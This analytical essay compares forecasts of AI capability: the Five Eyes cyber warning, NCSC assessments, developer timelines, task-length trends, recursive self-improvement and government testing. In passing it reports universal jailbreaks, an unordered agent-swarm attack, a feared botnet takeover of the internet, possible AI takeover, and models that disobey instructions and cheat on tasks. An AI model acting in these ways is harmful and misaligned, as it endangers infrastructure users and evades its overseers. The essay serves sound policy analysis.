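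A remark in Anthropic's protest supports the agencies better than the order does. Anthropic wrote that no developer can probably achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks at present, and that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. If so, a company that relies on developers' safeguards is protected only temporarily.

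CISA also acted on its worries around the same time by cutting the deadline for federal agencies to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days. It cited threats from AI, the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter reported. The Record described the rule as a triage system that applies the short deadline only to some flaws. Either way, the rule takes up government staff time and disrupts government systems, so it is better evidence than another press release that officials believed their warning.

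### Months, or 2028?

Five days before the joint statement, Horne mentioned a new NCSC assessment with a different date in his annual security lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. As quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology in Britain's critical national infrastructure. Legacy technology means old systems still in service, often without support from their makers, and critical national infrastructure includes power, water and hospitals.

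The host's own summary, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, states that attackers will "likely" exploit such vulnerabilities "at scale". This differs in two ways from the wording ITPro quoted. "Likely" is one step below "highly likely" on the British yardstick, and "at scale" requires many successful attacks, while a single one on an old pumping station might satisfy ITPro's wording. The NCSC may have made both judgements, because it could consistently consider some exploitation highly likely and widespread exploitation only likely. But "highly likely" is better attested, since it also appears in The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns*.

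The two timelines can both be right. In June the agencies forecast what models would be able to do, while Horne's lecture forecast how attackers would use them against a particular kind of target. Suppose a model that can break into old industrial controllers appears in October 2026, criminals get something similar in 2027, and the first serious attack on a water company follows early in 2028. The capability would have arrived within months and the attack within two years. An attack in the autumn of 2026 would also fulfil Horne's forecast, because "by 2028" sets only a latest date. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that 2028 was "not a distant horizon but the next product cycle".

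Still, the forecasts are a little hard to reconcile. Known flaws in unsupported systems are among the easiest to exploit, and the agencies themselves call such systems "easy targets" in their statement. If models were going to transform attacks within months, one might expect attackers to be using them against these systems well before 2028, and the NCSC to be almost certain of it.

The most likely explanation is that the 2028 date depends on the attackers' intentions and on events such as the outbreak of a conflict. Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about three-quarters had links to states. He described these states as "prepositioning", or gaining footholds now that they could use to cause mass disruption in a war. Such states may well hold back a capability they already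 have. If this explanation is right, the public can infer little from the date about how fast the NCSC expected models to improve.

### A familiar warning from unusual messengers

Satter called the statement "light on details" and observed that it mostly restated core security advice. Both points are fair, but the familiar advice is not evidence against the forecast. Kendall and Jarvis had already told companies in April that the measures against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. If AI mainly finds old weaknesses faster, the right response is to fix them sooner. A company that took the advice would be better off even if the models fell short of the forecast, which is one reason an agency might prefer to warn early.

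The missing detail is more serious, because without it a board cannot decide how much to spend. A company could double its security budget or merely move a planned upgrade from 2028 to 2027, and either would count as acting "now" under the statement.

Another criticism is that the threat is not wholly new. The former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief, who otherwise defends the warning, acknowledges that outside experts who examined the models had argued this. He replies that the speed of attacks has changed, and with it their potential volume. This is close to what the NCSC had been saying since 2024, so one can accept the amplification view and still expect rapid deterioration.

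His main defence is that the agencies must be seriously concerned to have issued a public warning together. Intelligence agencies normally guard their assessments, and he could not recall another joint public warning from the Five Eyes partners. His argument has some merit, but he overstates how rare such warnings were. Cyber security agencies from all five countries had published joint advisories before, including one in May 2023 on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure. The June 2026 warning was unusual because the heads of the agencies signed it personally and wrote to company boards about a future capability, with no particular attack to report.

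The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent", so they will have seen much of the same evidence and discussed it with one another. Their six signatures are therefore not six independent forecasts. Joint drafting also tends to remove whatever any one party is unsure about, which may explain why the statement contains no numbers. Outsiders can infer from the signatures that senior officials were worried, but very little about which capability worried them or when they expected it.

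### What the agencies said afterwards

New Zealand's NCSC immediately offered the most useful explanation. Robinson said that organisations should prepare for "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents" and for the business disruption that would follow. People can count vulnerabilities and incidents, which makes an increase in them easier to measure than a fundamental transformation.

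The British NCSC returned to the subject in its annual review, published on 3 November. Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", as quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He added that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but that the danger was its ability to find and exploit weaknesses organisations had tolerated for too long, at a scale and pace once unimagined. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, placed the rise "in the coming months" and linked it to the June statement.

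By then, part of what Robinson described was visible. According to Martin, officials took the surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were uncovering as evidence that the transformation was under way. Major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, so the visible change had been mostly on the defenders' side. But attackers can also use each published fix to find the flaw in systems whose owners are slow to install it.

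The incident figures support the same conclusion. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. Infosecurity Magazine reported 204 for the previous review. A change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could account for some of the fall, but the figures show no sign of attacks running out of control. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* adds that none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

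In the review itself, the NCSC went back to yardstick language. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. techUK also reported an expectation that AI-powered malware will likely feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is better than the one in June because it describes an event that people would recognise if it happened. The agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, gives the timing of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure as "within two years". Two years from November 2026 is almost the end of 2028, so if this is the judgement from Horne's lecture, "by 2028" seems to have meant during that year rather than before it began.

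Around 1 December the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which treated the change as one that organisations had to respond to. Its summary described the progress of frontier models as "unrelenting". The six agencies, including the NCSC, had anticipated a transformation in June, a little over five months earlier. None of the six appears to have explained publicly whose expectations the models were supposed to exceed.

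## What AI developers predict

AI developers were publishing dated forecasts well before the Five Eyes statement. Most of these forecasts concern research and office work rather than hacking. Some are firm predictions, while others are company goals or an executive's worries.

### "Powerful AI" and automated researchers

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. In its summary of the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

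It defined "powerful AI" by four properties. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines. It could use everything a person uses for digital work, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

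That is much more definite than the agencies' June 2026 forecast, although Anthropic gave no probability. The company attributed it to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote there that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so the company had turned an early possibility into an expectation. In another long essay in January 2026, according to Semafor's summary, Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI "could be two years away". That points to early 2028, but "could be" describes how soon it might happen rather than when it probably will, so he may not have changed his mind.

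OpenAI aims to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Lermen (2026) describes the automated researcher as a fully automated research system made up of many agents, and treats both goals as predictions by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But a company can reasonably aim for a date that it has only an even chance of meeting, so the goals show that OpenAI considers these dates feasible but not necessarily likely.

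Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the few insiders to have published a probability. In May 2026, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. He also gave about 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder. A British intelligence analyst with the same figures would call the event "unlikely" in 2027 and "likely" by the end of 2028. The word "plausibly" makes the forecast hard to settle, because people could disagree about whether a model could build a successor that nobody had asked it to build.

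### The trend in task length

AI developers forecast capability by measuring how fast models are improving, extending the trend, and then allowing for AI speeding up AI research.

The measurements come mostly from METR, a research organisation that estimates the time horizons of new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks, all at a 50% success rate. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven.

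If the time horizon was twelve hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 24 hours in July, 48 hours in November and 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, in March 2027. Anthropic wrote that, if the trend held, tasks that take a skilled person days could come into range in 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, the horizon would still pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about October 2027.

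The measurements are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most to the forecast. METR could only estimate Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Test tasks also have a fixed goal and a way of scoring the result, whereas people working on a real three-week project often find in the second week that the goal was wrong. A model that fails half the time is also a poor choice for work that nobody checks. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate, but the tasks that a model completes that reliably are shorter.

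Anthropic accepts that the trend could flatten if larger training runs bring diminishing returns, or if chips or electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same exponential curve. That is decent evidence for another year of progress, but weaker evidence for longer forecasts, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

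### AI that helps to build AI

A model that can do weeks of work is still far from one that can replace a laboratory. The developers expect a feedback loop to close that gap within a year or two, as AI helps build a better model, which then helps even more with the next one. They call this *recursive self-improvement* when the whole process runs without people.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also too high.

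Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The absolute figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't show that Anthropic can now train Claude 52 times faster, but the improvement in under a year is large.

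In each of these cases, somebody had already chosen the problem. Choosing the problem is harder, and Anthropic's evidence on whether AI can do it is more mixed. In one project, a group of Claude agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

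In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong track, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. According to a footnote, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge in the main test was also a Claude model. The results suggest that Claude gives useful advice when a researcher has gone wrong, but that its advice is usually worse than the researcher's own choice when the work is going well.

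How much this matters depends on the steps that don't speed up, because they limit the pace of the whole. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, and Anthropic itself cites it. If people must do 10% of the work of building a model, and AI does the other 90% ten times faster, the whole job takes 19% of the original time, so it goes about five times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job could go at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

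### A year of research in five weeks

The fullest statement of the feedback argument is a paper published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors included Pachocki and Clark, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures do not commit their employers to the paper's claims.

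An *intelligence explosion* would compress years of AI progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by a research institute, explains how one could happen. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. Because software can be copied, a model as good as those people could add the equivalent of millions more, and the copies would then build better models. The summary notes that Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Those figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

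According to the paper's figures, as reported in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing gets in the way, so a year's research would take about five weeks. The paper cites projections that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. It suggests that the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point.

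The paper lists many of the obstacles that could slow progress. Models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. Data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. That training time is hard to reconcile with the tenfold figure, because the field would have to make what is now two and a half years of progress during a single three-month training run. Either training would have to become much shorter, or most of the gains would have to come from improvements that don't require a new model.

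Few people dispute the measurements, and the extension into 2027 works even at the old rate of progress. But Clark's 60%, OpenAI's goal for 2028 and the intelligence explosion all depend on the third step, in which AI takes over the part of research that people still do best. The evidence that AI will do this comes mainly from the companies themselves and covers less than a year. The futurist Ramez Naam, who took the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

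*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off as AI does more of the research. More data may not settle the argument, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can each read the same figures as support. For example, a rise from 1% to 26% could mean that full automation is a year away, or that AI has done the easiest quarter of the work first.

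### The forecasts since the summer

Amodei (2026) took a sharper tone in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He called for developers to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

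He also wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei was using the term loosely, for AI that does a growing share of the work while people remain involved. Three months earlier, in June, Anthropic had used it for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and had written that "we are not there yet". His statement therefore did not mean that his company had since passed that milestone. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his second essay, of 30 November, separates the two meanings and reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for an AI that builds its successor without human participation.

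In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to him, he thought that present models could not yet build a successor alone but might be able to soon. Anthropic had also put off the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A developer, unlike an intelligence agency, can delay the thing it is forecasting, so its forecast is partly a statement about its own plans. If companies or governments slow the work, as Amodei wants, a missed date will not show that the underlying estimate was wrong.

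Other insiders made claims at least as dramatic that autumn. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences, but he didn't say when superintelligence would arrive or how to recognise it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

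Forecasters outside the companies also brought their dates forward in November, after METR published a report on Anthropic's internal progress. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The post calls such reactions somewhat overdone. It puts the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and advises people to have plans that would also work if full automation took longer.

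### The dissenters

Expectations differ across the industry, and sometimes within a single company. In July 2026, weeks after the Five Eyes warning and four months before Wang's post, his boss Mark Zuckerberg said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark reflects how high his hopes had been as much as how the agents had progressed. Still, "industry expectations" clearly covered a wide range, and a model could exceed some of them while falling short of others.

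Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to start his own company, disagrees with the forecasts more fundamentally. He was still arguing in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Language models learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a small child learns far more about it by looking and touching. He wants systems that learn an internal model of the world, mostly from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

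He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step had a 1% chance of going irretrievably wrong, the model would get through 100 steps only 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The weak point is the assumption that errors can't be corrected. A model can run its code, see it fail and try something else, and it is difficult to see how time horizons could have grown from four minutes to twelve hours if mistakes always accumulated in this way.

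LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, and it counts against the part of Anthropic's 2025 definition that has AI running laboratories and robots. But hacking takes place almost entirely in code and text, where language models have the most training data, so the agencies could be right about cyber attacks even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence.

### What developers expect in cyber security

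The developers have based their predictions about hacking more on what their models can already do than on extrapolation. Anthropic wrote in its June report that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave vetted organisations access to it. Defenders' main difficulty had therefore shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. Anthropic expected major changes in the world even if models stopped improving. If that is right, companies have reason to fix security flaws urgently, whatever they believe about an intelligence explosion.

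In June, Amodei also warned of risks beyond cyber security, writing that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He used "autonomy risks" to mean dangers from AI systems acting on their own. The attack on Hugging Face the following month was a fair example.

That attack led to the most specific cyber forecast by any of these executives. In September Amodei worried that a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. The swarm could do this with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

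This forecast is as alarming as anything in the newspaper versions of the Five Eyes warning, and much clearer than the warning itself. Amodei described an event and a timeframe but gave no probability, and "it's my worry" could mean 5% or 50%. He was also forecasting only what a swarm could do, so the absence of any such botnet in September 2027 would not prove him wrong. In his scenario, as at Hugging Face, no state or criminal would have ordered the attack.

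How soon other developers can match Mythos Preview matters a great deal to the agencies. Amodei's November essay, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, not forecasting hacking capability. If the rule also holds for hacking, American rivals would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by about that autumn, and Chinese developers would match it by April 2027 at the latest. The agencies' estimates are similar, in that they also measure the gap in months.

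## Whether the two sides are forecasting the same thing

In March 2025 Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. Two months later the NCSC judged fully automated advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027". These forecasts could both be right, because Anthropic was writing about what a model would be able to do, and the NCSC about what attackers would manage to build with one. The gap between agencies and developers comes partly from such differences and partly from real disagreement.

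### Eight forecasts side by side

The table breaks eight of the forecasts described so far into their parts. Percentages next to British probability terms come from the yardstick.

| Forecast | Predicts | Threshold | Date | Probability | Actor | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | Use | "More advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations | Before 2025 | Unlikely (≈25–35%) | Attackers with data, expertise and money | No significant breakthrough in transformative AI |
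| Anthropic, March 2025 | Capability | Powerful AI, defined by four properties | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None ("we expect") | None | None |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Capability and use | Advanced attacks automated from end to end | To 2027 | Unlikely (≈25–35%) | Skilled attackers | None |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Harm | More intrusions with more impact, no amount given | To 2027 | Highly likely (≈80–90%) | All attackers | None |
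| Clark, May 2026 | Capability | AI research and development without people | End of 2028 | 60% or more | A developer's AI system | None |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | Capability | Exceeding "current industry expectations" | Months | None ("anticipated") | None | None |
| Horne, June 2026 | Use | AI used against known flaws in old critical systems | By 2028 | Highly likely (≈80–90%) | Attackers | None |
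| Amodei, September 2026 | Capability | A botnet that takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months | None ("my worry") | A swarm of AI agents | Agents more capable but no better behaved |

Each row covers a different question. The agencies usually have an attacker in mind and give a probability, but leave the threshold vague. The developers describe the threshold in more detail and, apart from Clark, give no probability. None of the developers' three forecasts involves a criminal or a hostile state.

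The Five Eyes statement is the only agency forecast in the table that is purely about models, and it sounds the most like a developer's. This is some evidence that forecasts differ more because of what they cover than because of who makes them. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months before the statement, so the agencies may instead have changed their minds.

A forecast can also be about access to models, which comes after capability and before use. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, also read the June statement as a forecast of public availability. That forecast could be wrong if the models did everything the agencies anticipated but the public could not use them.

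### How both 2025 forecasts could be true

Anthropic published a weaker and a stronger version of its forecast. In its submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives only an earliest date, within a period that runs to the end of 2027. It used the firmer "we expect" in its web summary. The weaker version hardly conflicts with any other forecast, so the comparison is interesting only with the stronger one.

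A system that met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI could probably run an advanced cyber attack, though Anthropic did not predict this. It told the White House only that it anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas such as biological weapons and cyber security. Even if such a system arrived on time and was capable enough, somebody would still have to get hold of it, overcome its safeguards and build an attack that needed no human guidance before the NCSC's period ended.

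Invented numbers can show when the two forecasts are compatible. Suppose "we expect" means a 70% chance that powerful AI arrives before the deadline, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that attackers automate an advanced attack with something weaker. The overall chance of such an attack then stays within the NCSC's 35% only if attackers have at most about a 46% chance of automating one by the deadline when powerful AI does arrive in time (70% of 46% is 32%, and 30% of 10% adds another 3%). If that chance were 80%, the total would be 59%, and the NCSC should have written "likely".

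The forecasts therefore conflict only if one assumes that attackers probably make full use of a new capability within months of its appearance. Neither organisation stated that assumption.

Two ambiguities in the NCSC's sentence affect how much the premise matters. "To 2027" could mean up to the start of that year or through to its end. If powerful AI arrived in February 2027, attackers would have ten months if the period includes that year and no time if it doesn't. The NCSC also called the *development* of such attacks unlikely, rather than their use. If a laboratory demonstration counts as development, criminals' habits are irrelevant, because a company's own security testers could build such an attack soon after the model was ready.

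### How fast attackers adopt a capability

The evidence for slow adoption comes mainly from ordinary criminals. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the underground forum Dread, divides the trade into six stages. Most of the talk about AI was in the stage where fraudsters build up their abilities. AI had become routine there, and posts about it attracted no more engagement than others. AI first came up in the execution stage 18 months after ChatGPT's release (about May 2024), and in the extraction stage after 27 months (about February 2025). These two stages accounted for only 8 of more than 1,000 AI events.

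If attackers took 18 months to adopt a powerful AI that arrived at the end of 2026, they would be using it by mid-2028, and the NCSC's forecast would be right on either reading of its date. But 18 months may be an overestimate, because fraudsters who profit from AI have little reason to post about it, and the chatbots of 2023 offered criminals far less than powerful AI would.

Legitimate users have sometimes adopted AI faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Hackers don't need regulatory approval, so they probably adopt AI more like programmers than hospitals. Even so, a one-year delay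 starting in late 2026 would last almost until the end of 2027.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that attackers need stealth and reliability, so they may avoid agents that are costly and fail unpredictably. But it also points out that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still paid off at scale, that adoption tends to be rapid once automation cuts costs, and that agents can change the economics of an attack without replacing people entirely. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't contradict the NCSC's judgement, which holds as long as attackers still need a person at some point. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. A state had evidently adopted the technology quickly, but the attack was not fully automated.

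*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts that only some attackers will exploit frontier capabilities early, while many criminals will buy packaged services that write phishing kits or adapt published exploits. One capable state would be enough to prove the NCSC's judgement on automated attacks wrong, so the relevant speed is the quickest attacker's. The evidence from Dread is about ordinary fraudsters, which makes it less reassuring for the NCSC.

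Forecasts of harm depend much more on typical attackers, and also on defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that defenders often adopt AI tools later than attackers, which can leave flaws open for long periods.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) names two preconditions for a world in which people without technical knowledge can launch attacks: AI must keep improving, and attackers must get hold of a model that will help them. It examines neither, but notes that many predictions rest on them, citing *AI 2027* and the NCSC's 2024 assessment. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress, with widespread autonomous attacks by February 2027. The NCSC, however, forecast more and better attacks of familiar kinds, which could happen without any autonomous attacks.

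### Official outlooks without probabilities

Some official outlooks cover both fast and slow progress without predicting either. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026, a week before the Five Eyes statement. It describes five scenarios based on three trajectories of AI capability. On the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. On the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all such tasks from 2029. GO-Science considers the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work.

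The number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is either. For the first edition, in 2023, GO-Science took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Two of the five current scenarios involve a slowdown, but this doesn't mean GO-Science sees a 40% chance of one.

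The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable, while in the last it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. Such a wide range would be hard to prove wrong.

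Planners can still learn a good deal from a range. GO-Science's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same capability score but very different security. Defences generally keep pace with attacks in Slow Burn but generally fall behind in Open Frontier, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. A hospital therefore can't count on a slowdown in AI to keep it safe, and the gap between open and closed models, which GO-Science currently puts at about three months, is worth watching. Planners can also look for measures that help in every scenario, such as replacing unsupported software.

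The range is much less useful for setting a budget. Suppose a water company could spend £10 million now to prevent a £40 million loss in a world where attackers outpace defenders. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that world is above 25%. "Plausible" could mean 5% or 60%, so the company can't use it to decide whether to spend the money. If the NCSC judged that world "unlikely", the company would at least know that the spending was just about worthwhile.

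GO-Science rightly argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep, but planners still have to choose a plan, and they usually assume probabilities without stating them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and used only three of the five. That is a sensible way to find where the health service might fail, but it cannot show which projects would waste money if AI progress slowed.

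The limits of a scenario range are also implicit forecasts. Even on GO-Science's slowest trajectory, AI outperforms experts in cyber security by 2030 and completes cyber security tasks that take an experienced person days. This is a more definite forecast about models than either NCSC assessment contains. The 2023 edition had a scenario called "AI Disappoints", which GO-Science replaced with Slow Burn to reflect more clearly that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". The OECD included a scenario in which AI progress plateaus, so the two ranges differ on how little AI might progress.

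Developers might well think the middle of the OECD's range is too low. In its "progress continues" scenario, AI can do many professional tasks by 2030 that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If Anthropic's trend holds, the time horizon will pass 160 hours in about June 2027, or about May 2028 at the older, slower rate. But the trend covers only software tasks, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario would arrive early.

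### Some of the disagreement is real

The forecasts differ only partly because the two sides are answering different questions. In January 2024, the NCSC assumed that no breakthrough would produce transformative AI within two years. Transformative AI in this sense is close to what Anthropic later called powerful AI. By making this assumption, the NCSC took a position on how fast models would improve, and all its later judgements depended on that position.

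An assumption of this kind can also make a forecast sound more reassuring than its authors intend. Suppose an analyst gives some attack a 30% chance without a breakthrough and an 80% chance with one, and thinks a breakthrough has a 20% chance. The overall chance is 40%, which she would report as a "realistic possibility". If she assumes there will be no breakthrough, she reports the 30% chance as "unlikely", and most readers will forget the assumption.

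The NCSC's assumption covered only the two years to January 2026, which ended well before the date Anthropic forecast, so the assumption did not contradict that forecast. The NCSC did not repeat the assumption in May 2025, when it warned that technical surprise was likely.

The NCSC's forecasts about ordinary models are better evidence of disagreement. In May 2025, as in 2024, it expected only attackers with money, data and expertise to be capable of the most advanced uses of AI. Its analysts are unlikely to have treated expertise as scarce if they expected an AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner within two years.

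Most of the apparent contradiction of 2025 arises because Anthropic was forecasting models while the NCSC was forecasting attackers, but the NCSC also seems to have expected weaker models than Anthropic did. It is impossible to say how much weaker, because the NCSC never gave a forecast for the models themselves.

### Wording that would allow a comparison

The two sides would have to answer the questions about capability, use and harm separately, with the same thresholds and dates, and give a number for each. For example:

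- By 31 December 2027, at least one AI model will be able to break into a defended test network and copy a chosen file without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The task would take a skilled team two weeks.
- If a model passes that test, a state or criminal group will carry out a comparable attack on a real organisation within the following twelve months, with nobody guiding the AI after the start.
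- If such an attack takes place, another one like it will interrupt an essential service in a Five Eyes country for at least a day within a further year.

If Anthropic put the chance of a model passing the test at 80% and the NCSC put it at 30%, they would disagree about models. If they agreed on the test but not on what followed, they would disagree about attackers or defenders, and could argue about the evidence for that. They could also hold the same view but appear to disagree. Suppose both gave a model an 80% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, a 40% chance of a real attack following. The chance of both events would be 32%, so Anthropic could announce that it expected the model while the NCSC called the attack "unlikely".

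## What government testers can see, and how fast an assessment goes out of date

If Anthropic and the NCSC disagree about what models will be able to do, one of them may have better evidence. A developer can use its next model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. The British government has been trying to reduce that advantage since November 2023, when the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) began evaluating frontier models, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some developers let AISI test their models before release, and AISI works with the NCSC on the resulting advice.

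In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in April 2026, and no model had completed any of them before April 2025.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Trends are the most useful thing AISI produces for forecasters, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI measures one. AISI starts with a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The length of each exercise is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest.

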